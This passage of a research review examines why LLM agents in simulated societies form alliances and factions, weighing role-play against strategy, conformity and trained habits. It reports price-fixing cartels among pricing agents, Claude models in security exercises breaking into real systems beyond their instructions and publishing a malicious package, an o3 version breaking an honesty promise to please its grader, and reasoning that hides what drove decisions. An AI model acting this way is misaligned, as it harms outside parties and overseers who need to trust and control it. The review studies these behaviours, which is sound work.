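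The most dramatic alliances appear in *Artificial Leviathan* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). Nine agents running on GPT-3.5 could farm, trade, donate or rob each day. A victim could resist or concede, and conceding created a permanent pact in which the robber took what it liked and was expected to protect the victim from others. In all four baseline runs every agent ended up under a single ruler, by day 21 in the run described in detail. Robbery, at first more than 60% of actions, then declined. When the researchers cut the agents' memory from 30 events to one, reaching a single ruler took more than 90 days on average, which suggests that agents submitted because they remembered losing. The prompts weaken this interpretation considerably, because the agents were following a rule for submission that the researchers had written. The researchers told victims to pick the option with the most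 utility, and that resistance would stop being the correct choice only after many defeats by the same robber.

### High prices without an agreement

Firms that keep prices high together gain at their customers' expense, but if they undercut each other, both end up with less. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested whether agents would avoid undercutting each other without being told to. Two GPT-4 agents each set the price of a product for 300 periods. Each saw both firms' prices and its own sales and profits for the last 100 periods, and could leave notes for itself. The agents could not communicate with each other. The prompt told them to maximise long-run profit, but did not tell them that the competitor was a machine.

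In 21 runs with each of two prompts, prices generally settled above the single-period Nash equilibrium. The first prompt repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability. The second encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. Although the payoffs were identical, the first prompt led to clearly higher prices and to total profits close to those of a monopoly. Agents with the first prompt also knew, when asked, that lower prices sell more, so missing information does not explain the difference.

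To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues read the agents' notes, some of which warned against starting a price war. They then reset the runs to early periods, replaced an agent's notes with such a warning, and compared its next price with the original. Across 3,024 such tests, prices rose by about 5% of the monopoly markup, the gap between a monopolist's price and its cost. Notes about undercutting the competitor lowered prices by about the same amount. The agents also followed each other's prices. Under the first prompt, a one-unit price cut by the competitor was followed by a cut of about 0.10 units in the next period, compared with 0.02 under the second.

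Theorists expect this of firms that keep prices high by punishing price cuts. The resets also show that the notes affected the prices, but not where the fear of price wars came from, since a model playing a cautious shopkeeper would also write such notes and act on them.

Algorithms can learn to keep prices high from payoffs alone. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) obtained high prices from Q-learning, a method that learns from the rewards of its own actions and is not trained on text. Their algorithms punished price cuts for a while and then gradually returned to cooperation. Q-learning needs a long period of training, but language models reached high prices within 300 periods, so they probably bring something useful from their own training, whether a skill at reasoning about competitors or a familiar lesson about price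 wars.

Later work has found limits to this result but has also extended it. Fish and colleagues report that it also holds with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model. In *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, models from every major developer were told to maximise profit and were given an optional chat channel, which they repeatedly used to form cartels. One agent proposed to another, "Let's set all asks at 63 next cycle". Of these market results, this is the closest to a faction, because the sellers made explicit agreements with one another against the buyers.

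Bichler and colleagues studied price competition in a harsher market, where the products are identical and the cheaper seller takes every customer. In such markets, most ordinary learning algorithms push prices down almost to cost. Language-model agents kept prices high if they saw the full history of both firms' prices and set a new price each period. If they saw only a summary of their own profits and issued a set of price probabilities every 25 periods, they moved towards the competitive price. The payoffs were the same in both versions. A strategist might well behave this way, since it is hard to reward or punish a competitor whose prices you can't see. But the finding means that high prices in one set-up don't reliably predict what the same model will do in another.

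### Stories about people who calculate

The main objection to all this evidence is that characters in stories also act strategically. Merchants in novels avoid price wars, raiders attack the weak, and hungry villagers steal. A model that continues such a story will make many sensible choices without comparing payoffs. Fish and colleagues leave open what in a model's training causes it to avoid price wars, but they consider it plausible that published documents on competition law, including papers like theirs, directly influence the prices it sets.

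An agent that makes sensible choices in one setting could be role-playing or acting strategically. The strategic account needs evidence that the agent's choices change when the payoffs do, including in settings where the familiar move becomes a mistake.

Some of the experiments above did change real payoffs. Agents in Sugarscape attacked somewhat more where sugar was scarce, and donations in the Energy Society stopped when tokens became cheap. In both cases, however, the story changed along with the payoffs. Readers expect theft in a story about famine more than in one about a good harvest, and a story in which nobody collapses gives agents no one to rescue.

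A cleaner test would change a payoff without changing the scene. Comparing group favouritism that lowers an agent's payoff with group favouritism that doesn't comes close to this, but an open-ended world such as Emergence World has no payoff table to change. In Sugarscape, an experimenter could keep the famine but let the winner of a fight take only a tenth of the loser's sugar, and state this rule in the prompt. Agents that weigh the prize against the risk of death should attack less often, while agents acting out a famine would have little reason to stop.

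## Other explanations, and how to tell them apart

If agents in Sugarscape kept attacking after the prize had shrunk to a tenth of its original size, that would count against the strategic account, but it would not be enough to establish the role-play account. The agents might be copying raids they had seen, or repeating a behavior that their model produces under most prompts. The two main accounts could also both be partly right, with the story giving an agent its goal and the agent then pursuing that goal competently. Experiments can separate these explanations, though some of the obvious designs do not work.

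### Doing what the group does

Norm conformity means doing what one has seen one's group do, whether or not it benefits oneself. Suppose a newcomer to Vera and Oskar's town sees her neighbours on the north bank refuse to trade with the south bank. Her persona contains no grudge, and the southerners offer better prices. If she also refuses, but would have traded had she seen her neighbours trade, she is conforming. A few founders with a real quarrel could therefore leave behind a faction whose later members have no reason of their own to maintain it.

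Labels alone can produce a weak version of faction-like behaviour. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, gave 12 models questions with one correct answer, together with the same wrong answer from seven peers. When the peers had no label, the models gave up their own answer for the wrong one in 13.3% of trials. This rose to 16.4% when the prompt put the model and its peers in "Group Blue", and fell to 4.2% when it put the peers in "Group Green". The colours were arbitrary, and no answer earned a reward. But each trial was a single decision with scripted peers, and a faction needs repeated decisions. Most of the group effects also disappeared when the models reasoned before answering, although the colour groups still differed, at 8.0% with peers from the same group and 4.8% with peers from the other.

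A model may also copy its peers because they seem to know something, which a strategist would do too. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) removed this motive by asking whether a group should display a banana or an apple, a question with no right answer. They gave the agent a private preference for one fruit and told it that several colleagues preferred the other. Four of six models switched to their colleagues' choice more often when the vote was public than when it was secret. GPT-5.1 hardly reacted to whether the vote was public, but it switched much more often when told that the vote would affect later evaluations. A good evaluation is a payoff, so GPT-5.1's behavior fits the strategic account at least as well as conformity.

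Conformity and strategy are easier to tell apart when they predict opposite behavior. *Exploit or conform?* (Klingborg, Cimpeanu and Stewart, 2026) used the Snowdrift game, in which two players each gain $3 if at least one of them pays a $1.50 cost, which they split if both pay. A player gets $2.25 if both pay, $1.50 if only that player pays, $3 if only the other does, and nothing if neither does. Paying earns more on average if the other player pays less than two thirds of the time, and free-riding earns more above that. The prompt also gave the percentage of the community who believed that paying was good. As this percentage rises, a conformist should pay more often and a strategist less often.

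When the prompt didn't suggest how the community's beliefs should matter, all three models tended to pay less often as the percentage of the community that believed in paying rose. In the plainest version of the prompt, they paid least often when that percentage was between 65% and 90%, roughly where free-riding becomes the better choice. The trend reversed when the prompt added that the user cared about money, being consistent and agreeing with the community. This is a kind of conformity, but the prompt had made agreement one of the user's goals, and a model that pursued those goals competently would have given the same advice.

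Asking agents about norms is another option, but the question can change the behavior. In *Behavior is Not Enough*, Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026) had 12 agents play a public goods game in groups of four. Each agent received ten units a round and chose how many to put into a shared pot, which the software multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally, so each unit contributed returned only 0.4 units to the agent who gave it. After each round, the researchers privately asked every agent what others typically give and what one ought to give. When agents had given less than they thought they ought to, they tended to make up about a fifth of the shortfall in the next round, as we would expect if they were following a norm. But the questioning itself raised contributions in all four models, by 0.58 to 1.39 units.

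### Habits from training

A trained disposition is a tendency, such as splitting resources evenly, that a model shows across most prompts because of its training. An agent that shares with everyone will seem allied with whoever lives next door, and an agent that retaliates for every slight will start feuds in any town.

Models differ widely in how often they cooperate. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games. With the same games and prompts, GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 71.5%. A model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its size or reasoning ability did. Between generations, cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5% in OpenAI's small models and rose from 8.3% to 56.8% in Google's Flash models. Upgrading the model in a simulated town could therefore produce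 different factions even if the personas and payoffs stayed the same.

Games with a known last round help distinguish habitual cooperation from strategic cooperation. In the last round of a prisoner's dilemma, nobody can punish a betrayal later, so betrayal is the best response. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time up to the ninth of ten rounds, and never in the tenth. An agent would behave this way if it protected its reputation only while the reputation was useful. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 56.9% of final rounds, which looks more like a habit. Affonso adds that such models may not be inclined to reason backwards from the last round.

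A trained disposition can also be a tendency to respond to circumstances, which makes it harder to tell from strategy. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared base models from seven families of small models with later versions that had gone through post-training, the stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. When the return on each contributed unit in a public goods game was lowered from 0.8 to 0.4, cooperation fell by about 3 percentage points in the base models and about 10 in the post-trained versions. The post-trained versions also cooperated less overall. Across six games, their cooperation dropped by another 8 to 11 points when they could see the last 40 rounds instead of the last two, compared with about 1 point for the base models. In these families, post-training made the agents less cooperative but more responsive to payoffs and history.

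Post-training may also make models underestimate feuds. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) tested how well 120 pairs of base and post-trained models predicted people's choices in games. The base model did better in 213 of 235 comparisons on games with many rounds, where people reciprocate and retaliate, but the post-trained models did better on one-shot games. They conclude that post-training shifts models towards behavior that people approve of. But they tested only predictions about people, and a model may play differently from how it predicts people will.

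Dispositions are less stable than these averages suggest. Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025), in *Benevolent Dictators?*, question earlier findings about how generously models divide money, because slight changes to the prompt can alter the result. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) reports that a trivial rewording moved the same model from rarely following a pre-filled choice to often following it. A claim about a model's disposition therefore needs tests with several wordings.

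### Characters who strategise

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) compare a language model to a novelist, who can write a convincing swindler without swindling anyone. In one of their examples, the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes a passage about Linda and her former colleague David. Linda asks David to recommend her for a senior post, unaware that he wants it himself, and he gives her a lukewarm reference that spoils her chances. To continue such a passage well, a model has to track what David wants and which actions would get it for him.

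Agents in a simulated society could work in the same way. The persona and the setting would determine what the character wants, and the model would then work out which allies could help. Suppose Vera's story makes her want above all to see Oskar humiliated. She will ally with whoever can bring that about and drop them when someone more useful appears. If the mayor's office loses its value, she will carry on as before, because she never wanted the office. An experimenter who assumed she did would wrongly conclude that she does not strategise.

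A model writes a calculated alliance the same way it writes a sentimental one, by playing a character, so role-play and strategy are not competing explanations of how it produces its text. Marks and colleagues argue that post-training itself refines a character, the helpful Assistant, so removing the persona prompt still leaves the model playing one. They leave open whether a model might also have aims of its own behind the character.

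The choice between role-play and strategy is real if the question is what the alliances depend on, as it is for a marketplace operator trying to break up a cartel. Even among strategising sellers, goals matter to the operator, because a penalty will deter a seller that wants profit but may not deter one that wants to ruin a rival.

Agents that are only role-playing a faction can still do harm. In its September 2026 assessment of four incidents, Anthropic describes Claude models that broke into real organisations' systems during security exercises, although they had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access. Each model acted alone, and one published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed.

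### What each account predicts

In the table below, the experimenter changes one thing and holds the rest constant. The persona has its own column, separate from the rest of the story. "Observed history" means what an agent has seen others do.

| Account | New persona | New story | New payoffs | New observed history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | Factions fit the new character | Factions fit the new plot | No change | Change if the events suggest a different plot |
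| Strategic | No change if the stated goal is the same | No change if the stated goal is the same | Factions follow the payoffs | Change if the events show who makes a useful ally |
| Norm conformity | No change | No change | No change | Agents copy what their group did |
| Trained disposition | Little change | Little change | Little change, or the same response in every setting | Little change, or the same response in every setting |
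| Strategising character | Change if the character wants something else | Change if the character wants something else | Change if the payoffs affect what the character wants | Change if the events show who makes a useful ally |

Changing the history is the least informative of the four changes unless the experimenter looks at which way the agent's behaviour shifts, as in the Snowdrift game. Scripted group histories, which show an agent its group favouring the less profitable partner, apply the same idea to alliances. Replacing the model, which the table leaves out, is the most useful test for trained dispositions. Games with two equilibria, like the earlier alliance game, are an exception to the strategic row.

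Several of these causes can operate in one society, or even in one agent. The simplest experiment for measuring them varies two factors and tests every combination.

### A worked example

This example and its numbers are invented. Agent A can form a pair with B or with C. A pair splits its earnings equally, and the agent left out gets nothing. In one version of the game, A and B earn 12 together and any other pair earns 8, so A gets 6 with B and 4 with C. In the other version, A and C earn 12 and any other pair earns 8. A's persona includes an old friendship with either B or C. The experimenter runs each of the four combinations of game version and friend 100 times from a fresh start and counts the runs in which A allies with B.

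| | A–B earns 12 | A–C earns 12 |
|---|---|---|
| **B is the old friend** | 95 | 70 |
| **C is the old friend** | 40 | 10 |

The payoff effect is the average change when the richer partner is B instead of C and the friend stays the same:

payoff effect = [(95 − 70) + (40 − 10)] / 2 = 27.5 points

The story effect is the average change when the friend is B instead of C and the payoffs stay the same:

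story effect = [(95 − 40) + (70 − 10)] / 2 = 57.5 points

The interaction measures whether payoffs matter more with one friend than with the other:

interaction = (95 − 70) − (40 − 10) = −5 points

Chance alone would produce some differences. If an outcome has probability p, the share observed in n independent runs has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. Each of the two effects is half of a sum and difference of four such shares, so its standard error is

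½ √[(0.95 × 0.05 + 0.70 × 0.30 + 0.40 × 0.60 + 0.10 × 0.90) / 100] ≈ 0.038, or 3.8 points

The payoff effect is about seven standard errors from zero and the story effect about fifteen, so both are real. The interaction is calculated without dividing by two, so its standard error is 7.7 points, and the estimate of −5 points could easily be due to chance.

A's choices fit neither main account alone. When friendship and money pointed to different partners, A chose the friend in 70 of 100 runs if the friend was B and in 60 of 100 if the friend was C. Overall, A picked B slightly more often than C, in 215 of 400 runs. A habit of choosing the first partner listed could cause this, but it would add about the same amount to every cell, so it cancels out when measuring the effects of friendship and money.

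The story effect is twice the payoff effect, but this doesn't mean stories matter twice as much as payoffs in general, because the comparison depends on the size of each change. If the richer pair had earned 40, or if the persona had used "acquaintance" instead of "old friend", the payoff effect might have been larger than the story effect.

The experiment also cannot tell a friendship story from a character who calculates on a friend's behalf. Suppose A values each unit its friend earns at w units of its own. When the stranger is the richer partner, A gets 6 by leaving its friend and the equivalent of 4 + 4w by staying. If w is above ½, A should always choose the friend, just as an agent that ignored payoffs would. Raising the stakes can separate the two. If the richer pair earned 20, A would get 10 by leaving, and a character with w = 1, for whom staying is worth 8, should go. A calculating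 friend has a price. (Stories also contain friends who betray each other for a fortune, so even this test is imperfect.)

### Traps in the experiments

Payoff tables are common in game theory textbooks, so adding one may prompt a model to answer as such a textbook would. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) studied 12,000 pairs of agents in five languages and found that the scale of the payoffs affected cooperation. Multiplying every payoff by the same number leaves each best response unchanged, so the effect cannot be strategic in the ordinary sense. The worked example partly avoids this problem because its two versions contain the same numbers and differ only in which partner gets which. Another version could use 120 and 80. If it changed A's choices nearly as much as swapping the partners did, the payoff effect would no longer be good evidence of strategy.

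Telling agents to "act strategically" doesn't rule out role-play, because a strategist is also a role. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), a Gemini model wrote that its game had ten periods, that it would use backward induction, and that it should therefore attack from the start. A skilled player might reason this way, but so would a model writing a textbook solution. The experimenter can test for role-play by giving the same instruction in a game where loyalty earns the highest payoff. If the agent still betrays its partner, it is acting out a popular image of strategy.

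A weak model may try to follow the payoffs and fail, and the experimenter may mistake its errors for role-play. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, trained simple statistical tools to extract information about the opponent from three models' internal activity. In four of five tests, the activity contained a more accurate estimate than the models gave when asked. The models also used this information poorly, since the best response to it would have raised their payoffs in about 95% of games. An experiment on factions should therefore include questions that check understanding, such as which pair earns more, and a version with no friendship in it. If A picks the richer partner only half the time when B and C are both strangers, its choices in the other versions reveal little about whether it is role-playing.

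Ceiling effects hide real causes. In the fruit vote, one Llama model already followed its colleagues 100% of the time when the ballot was public, so Bito and colleagues could not tell whether a further motive would have added anything. Counts close to the ceiling also mislead. In the worked example, payoffs seem to matter less when B is the friend (25 points) than when C is (30 points), but a count of 95 leaves little room to rise. Log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), correct for this by stretching the scale near 0 and 100%. On that scale the payoff effect is 2.1 when B is the friend and 1.8 when C is, which reverses the order.

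The easiest way to exaggerate a finding is to count agents or days instead of runs. Suppose each run of the example lasted 20 days and the experimenter recorded A's partner every day. There would then be 2,000 observations in each cell, and the standard error would seem to fall below one point. But if A usually keeps its first partner, the later days add almost nothing. With m observations in each of n runs, and a correlation of ρ between observations in the same run, the effective number is

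nm / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If 100 runs last 20 days each and days within a run have a correlation of 0.9, the 2,000 daily observations are equivalent to about 110 independent ones. Fifty agents who talk to one another all day are not independent observations either, so researchers need to repeat the whole simulation. Each run of Muralidharan and colleagues' public goods game had 12 agents and 20 rounds, but they based their standard errors on the ten runs.

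### Agents' stated reasons

Agents in simulated societies often write out some reasoning before they act, but this text often leaves out what drove the decision, so reading it may not explain why a faction formed. Researchers usually test how faithful such reasoning is by adding a hint to a question, such as a remark that an expert favours answer B. If the model changes its answer to B, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites 2025 work by Chen and colleagues, in which reasoning models disclosed their use of hints in only 1 to 20% of cases. It also cites Young's 2026 tests of 12 open-weight models, whose faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Training method predicted faithfulness better than model size did. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) concludes from its review of the research that reasoning models are more faithful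 than other models but far from perfect.

A persona prompt can work like one of these hints. "C is an old friend" may tip A towards C even when A's reasoning mentions only reliability and long-term earnings. A model playing a loyal friend may also choose a partner because it is richer, then write about loyalty.

A model's written reasoning is more trustworthy when the model cannot do the task without it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports research supporting this and evidence that models often keep "reasoning" long after settling on an answer. An agent that must plan several trades ahead probably relies on its written plan. But an agent could label a neighbour an ally or a rival without any reasoning, and most signs of faction are of this simpler kind. *Lie to Me* (2026) likewise treats faithfulness as varying with the model and the task, so a good result in mathematics would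 not carry over to a simulated town.

Stated reasons are still useful as hypotheses. *Position* (2026) describes testing them by changing the factor that the agent says is decisive and checking whether its behavior changes as its reasoning implies. Suppose that in the worked example, A allies with C, its old friend and richer partner, in 90 of 100 runs and explains that C brings in more money. When B becomes the richer partner, A still chooses C in 60 of 100 runs, so the stated reason accounts for some of A's original choices but not most of them.

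Anthropic applied a similar test to the model that had published the malicious package. Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation in its reasoning, and Anthropic at first thought this was why it went ahead. The investigators later reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to the plan, with clearer evidence that the internet was real. The model then acknowledged that the target might be real in 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, but it still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of them, as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was live stopped it from uploading the package by the original route. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based on what the model wrote.

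### Instilling opposed beliefs

A better test changes what a model believes about rewards and leaves the prompt alone. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, developed one to find out whether a model does what its users and developers want or what its grader rewards. A grader is the automated process that scores a model's answers in training. As long as it rewards what the developers want, both kinds of model behave identically. The July 2026 study separated them in four steps:

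1. Generate thousands of fictional documents, such as memos and news articles, about a world in which the grader rewards one behavior and another authority, such as the company's leadership, wants the opposite.
2. Generate a second set in which the two preferences are swapped.
3. Train one copy of the model on each set.
4. Give both copies the same task and compare how often they show the behavior.

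If the copies side with the grader in both worlds, their behavior will differ between them in line with the grader's preferences. This test requires the two authorities to want opposite things. In earlier trials, the researchers instilled only one preference at a time. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that European law favored a certain coding style, concluded that the leadership must agree with the law, and adopted the style. Judged by the result alone, it would have seemed to care about European law.

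The researchers took two further precautions relevant to role-play. They kept the preferences out of the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve them, or recognise a test and do what it thought the tester wanted. They also made sure the documents described what each authority wanted and not how AI models behaved, because a model could have imitated descriptions of AI behaviour.

In one task, a version of OpenAI's o3 from late in its training had promised a supervisor that it would be honest, but could complete the job only by breaking the promise. It broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finished work, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Højmark and colleagues generally use log-odds to guard against ceiling effects, and on that scale the gap between the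 two conditions is about 4.2 for the later version and 0.7 for the earlier one. They also checked the method on models they had trained to please a known authority, and the method identified the right authority.

An experimenter could adapt the method to factions. One copy of a model would learn from documents about a town where partnerships between districts earn the most money but people admire loyalty to one's own district. The other copy's documents would describe a town where loyalty earns the most and people admire partnerships. Both copies would then run the same town with the same personas and no payoff table. Agents that chose the more profitable option in both versions would be acting strategically, while those that did what people admired would be conforming to a norm. If both versions produced the same factions, the personas or a trained habit would be a more likely cause. However,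 the test only works if the model recalls what it has learned when it acts, and Højmark and colleagues found that recall was low in some of their environments. Their results also come from coding tasks, and an agent's motives may be different in a simulated town.

Researchers can also change a model's internal activity directly. In *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026) found patterns of activity in a Llama model that corresponded to traits such as altruism and appetite for risk, and strengthened them. This changed the agents' choices more effectively than a basic persona prompt did, although more elaborate prompts narrowed the gap. Researchers could use the technique to make agents in a simulated society more altruistic without adding any words to the prompt that might suggest a story. A lack of effect would be harder to interpret,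 because when Sobotka and colleagues steered their models' internal beliefs about an opponent, the models' actions changed only slightly.

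## Removing or changing the personas

A persona ablation removes or replaces part of an agent's persona prompt and leaves everything else unchanged. It only requires editing a prompt, so it is much easier than changing a model's internal activity. Interpreting the result is harder, because deleting a persona simultaneously removes the plot it suggests, the goals it gives the agent, and the differences it creates between the agent and its neighbours.

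### Personas against a payoff table

In *When Personas Override Payoffs*, Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026) tested personas and payoffs together. Four agents play an environmental policy game in which each has one green action and one self-interested action.

| Role | Green action | Self-interested action |
|---|---|---|
| Industrialist | Invest in clean production | Pollute |
| Government | Regulate | Leave the rules alone |
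| Activist | Campaign | Save resources |
| Citizen | Buy green products | Buy cheap products |

A language model wrote 53 scenarios for the game, and the researchers checked them. Twelve are economic crises, such as a trade embargo. In these, the payoffs are meant to make it a Nash equilibrium for all four agents to choose the self-interested action, an outcome the researchers call the tragedy of the commons. In a debt crisis, for example, the Industrialist earns between 9.5 and 15 by polluting, depending on what the others do, and never more than 3 by producing cleanly. In the other 41 scenarios, the intended equilibrium is for all four to choose the green action.

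The experiment varied whether agents had personas and whether their prompts listed the payoffs. One persona, the Industrialist, was the head of a manufacturing conglomerate who prefers profit and flexibility but risks harsh regulation after repeated scandals. Agents without personas were numbered players in "a strategic game". Some prompts listed the payoffs for all 16 combinations of actions, while others left the agents to infer them from the scenario. Four models with between 7 and 32 billion parameters played every scenario five times in each of the four conditions, with the same model filling all four roles in a game.

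The table below shows how often the groups reached an equilibrium when they could see the payoffs.

| Model | Crises, with personas | Crises, without personas | Green scenarios, with personas | Green scenarios, without personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B | 0% | 90.0% | 74.6% | 16.6% |
| Qwen-7B | 0% | 65.0% | 97.6% | 52.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 0% | 90.2% | 50.2% |
| Llama-8B | 0% | 0% | 99.5% | 93.2% |

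When the agents could not see the payoffs, removing the personas made little difference. In the crisis scenarios, Qwen-7B reached an equilibrium in 6.7% of runs with or without personas, and the other models never did. In the green scenarios, no rate changed by more than 7 points. Manoranjan and Gaikwad conclude that personas override payoffs, and that strategic reasoning appears only when the persona is removed and the payoffs are visible.

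The models' choices involved little randomness, so the 60 crisis runs in each condition may provide little more information than 12 would. Even 12 runs would be enough to show a clear rise from 0% to 90%.

However, "override" is too strong a word for what happened in the crises. All four agents must choose selfishly to reach the intended equilibrium, but the Activist's persona includes a warning that silence risks losing momentum. An Activist that stays in character will campaign, so the group will miss the equilibrium even if the other three agents follow their payoffs exactly. In one published rationale, a Qwen-7B Industrialist with both a persona and a payoff table chose to pollute because the payoff for polluting was 15 or 14 and the payoff for clean production was very low, but its group still counts as a failure.

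The number of groups in which all four agents chose green supports the same conclusion. With personas and no payoff table, this happened in 27 of 60 crisis runs with Llama, 35 with Mistral, 19 with Qwen-32B and 17 with Qwen-7B. With personas and a payoff table, the count fell to zero for every model, so at least one agent in every group made the self-interested choice. The payoffs did influence agents with personas, but not enough to make all four agents in a group make that choice.

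### The strategist as a persona

The agents without personas still had a role, because their instructions told them to reason towards a Nash equilibrium. The actions also kept their names, and the agents could tell who the other players were, since one Llama agent without a persona considered what would happen if the government regulated and the activist campaigned. The comparison replaced the role of stakeholder with that of game theorist and kept the environmental scenario. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), an audit that also varies how personas are formatted, treats very similar wording as a persona: "You are a strategic participant focused on maximizing your long-term payoff."

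The green scenarios help to distinguish an agent that reads the payoff table from one that plays a hard-nosed strategist. An agent that reads the table should find the equilibrium in both the crises and the green scenarios. An agent that plays the strategist should find it in the crises, where selfishness is rewarded, but miss it in the green scenarios, where the green action is rewarded. Qwen-32B behaved more like the strategist. When the payoffs were shown, removing the personas cut the rate at which it found the equilibrium in the green scenarios from 74.6% to 16.6%. Among agents without personas, adding the payoff table, which contained the answer, cut that rate from 96.1% to 16.6%.

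The table was not especially hard to read, at least for the Industrialist. In one green scenario, a Llama agent worked out that clean production had an average payoff of 10.1 and polluting had one of −1.8. Perhaps the mention of strategic games and Nash equilibria prompted Qwen-32B to draw on the textbook tragedy of the commons, in which rational players ruin a shared resource.

Manoranjan and Gaikwad take the agents' reasoning as evidence of real payoff optimisation. In this condition, 99.7% of Qwen-32B's rationales used game-theoretic terms. But the prompt asked for an equilibrium, so an agent playing a game theorist would use those terms too. Llama and Mistral also used these terms often but never reached an equilibrium in the crises.

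The evidence for a hard-nosed strategist is only suggestive, because the equilibrium rates describe groups, not individual agents. If each of four agents independently made the right choice 64% of the time, all four would do so in only about 17% of runs (0.64⁴ ≈ 0.17). A single agent that almost always chose wrong could also prevent equilibrium in nearly every run.

The study's records contain no run in which all four agents chose the self-interested action, not even among the 54 crisis runs in which Qwen-32B reached an equilibrium. Either those groups found some other equilibrium or the outcome labels are faulty, in which case the counts of all-green groups may also be unreliable. The paper also reports that 88.6% of Qwen-32B's equilibria were tragedies, but this figure does not follow from its counts, since only 54 of the 88 equilibria (61%) came from crises.

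One of the study's prompt variants kept the personas but told the agents to maximise their numerical payoff and use the persona only for style. Comparing this variant with the ordinary personas could have shown the effect of changing the goal while keeping the character the same, but Manoranjan and Gaikwad do not report its equilibrium rates separately. All four models are also small and old by 2026 standards, so the results may not hold for the agents in recent societies.

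### Layers of political identity

The policy game has no lasting groups, but a simulated social network does. In *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026) based 500 agents on respondents to a large 2020 survey of American voters. Each agent had a private persona, which was included in every prompt it received and so shaped what it shared and whom it followed. It also had a public biography of at most 140 characters, which other agents could see. At each step, an agent read ten posts and could repost one, share a news headline or do nothing. If it reposted, it saw the biography and follower count of the post's author and decided whether to follow them.

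The researchers removed three layers of partisan identity, one after another:

1. **Loves and hates.** Survey respondents had rated parties, politicians and groups from 0 to 100. A rating of 90 or more became "You love" that person or group, and a rating of 10 or less became "You hate" it.
2. **Party identification**, such as "You are a strong Democrat."
3. **The vote cast in 2020.**

Even without these layers, an agent kept its ideology (for example, "slightly liberal"), its demographic details and the issues it considered important.

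To measure segregation between Democrats and Republicans, the researchers used the E-I index:

E-I index = (cross-party links − same-party links) / (cross-party links + same-party links)

An index of −1 means that no link crosses party lines. An earlier study of US legislators on Twitter found that 21.5% of links crossed party lines, an index of −0.57.

Removing the public biographies had little effect, and the network stayed heavily segregated. Removing the private personas as well moved it from almost complete segregation towards integration. Cross-party ties did not change when the loves and hates were removed, but removing party identification too produced the largest change. The pattern held across four models.

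The agents were already divided before they met. In a questionnaire given before the simulation, every Democratic agent with a full persona described Republicans as hypocritical, selfish and mean, and every Republican agent said the same of Democrats. The division therefore came from the personas and did not require a history of slights. The platform also didn't reward agents for following their own side, which makes their behavior hard to explain as strategy unless "You are a strong Democrat" gave the agent a goal, such as helping its party, as well as an identity.

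The layers overlap, which makes their separate effects harder to judge. An agent that loves Joe Biden, calls itself a strong Democrat and voted for Biden has three cues to the same party, and removing one leaves two. Removing the loves and hates might therefore have had a larger effect if the other cues had been removed first. Similarly, an agent's posts may reveal its party when its biography does not. Michailidis and colleagues conclude that the private persona matters more than how agents perceive one another, but it is safer to conclude that the biographies added little to what agents could learn from the posts.

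To test whether any strong preference would split the network, the researchers also added "You love soccer" to half of the personas and "You hate soccer" to the other half. Political segregation did not change. Segregation over soccer grew as the political statements were removed, but it soon levelled off and stayed far below political segregation. The content of a statement therefore matters, as the role-play account would predict, since the training text probably contains far more hostility between parties than between soccer fans and everyone else. Michailidis and colleagues suggest that the model also treats every line of a persona as an instruction, whereas a survey respondent may hold an opinion without caring much about it.

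No version of the personas matched every benchmark, with or without the partisan statements. Removing the loves and hates brought the agents' feelings towards the parties in line with those of the real respondents, but the agents still refused to follow their opponents. With all three layers removed, 46.0% of Democratic agents said they would follow a Republican. In a study of real Twitter users who followed politicians, only 33% of liberals followed conservatives.

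### Bare labels

Agents can also split over labels that lack the long history of conflict behind party names. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports an experiment with groups of nine and twelve agents running on models from different families. The agents exchanged messages about a question until they elected a leader or ran out of rounds. They formed no clusters without labels, but split into camps along family lines when the prompts labelled each agent with its model family.

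The experimenters then gave each agent the name of a family it didn't belong to. The camps formed along the false labels and only very weakly along the true families, so agents were not mainly recognising their own family by its style. Colour labels also produced camps, much as the blue and green labels had swayed single decisions in Soffer and colleagues' tests. *From Single to Societal* (2025) likewise reports that agents agree more readily with partners who share their persona.

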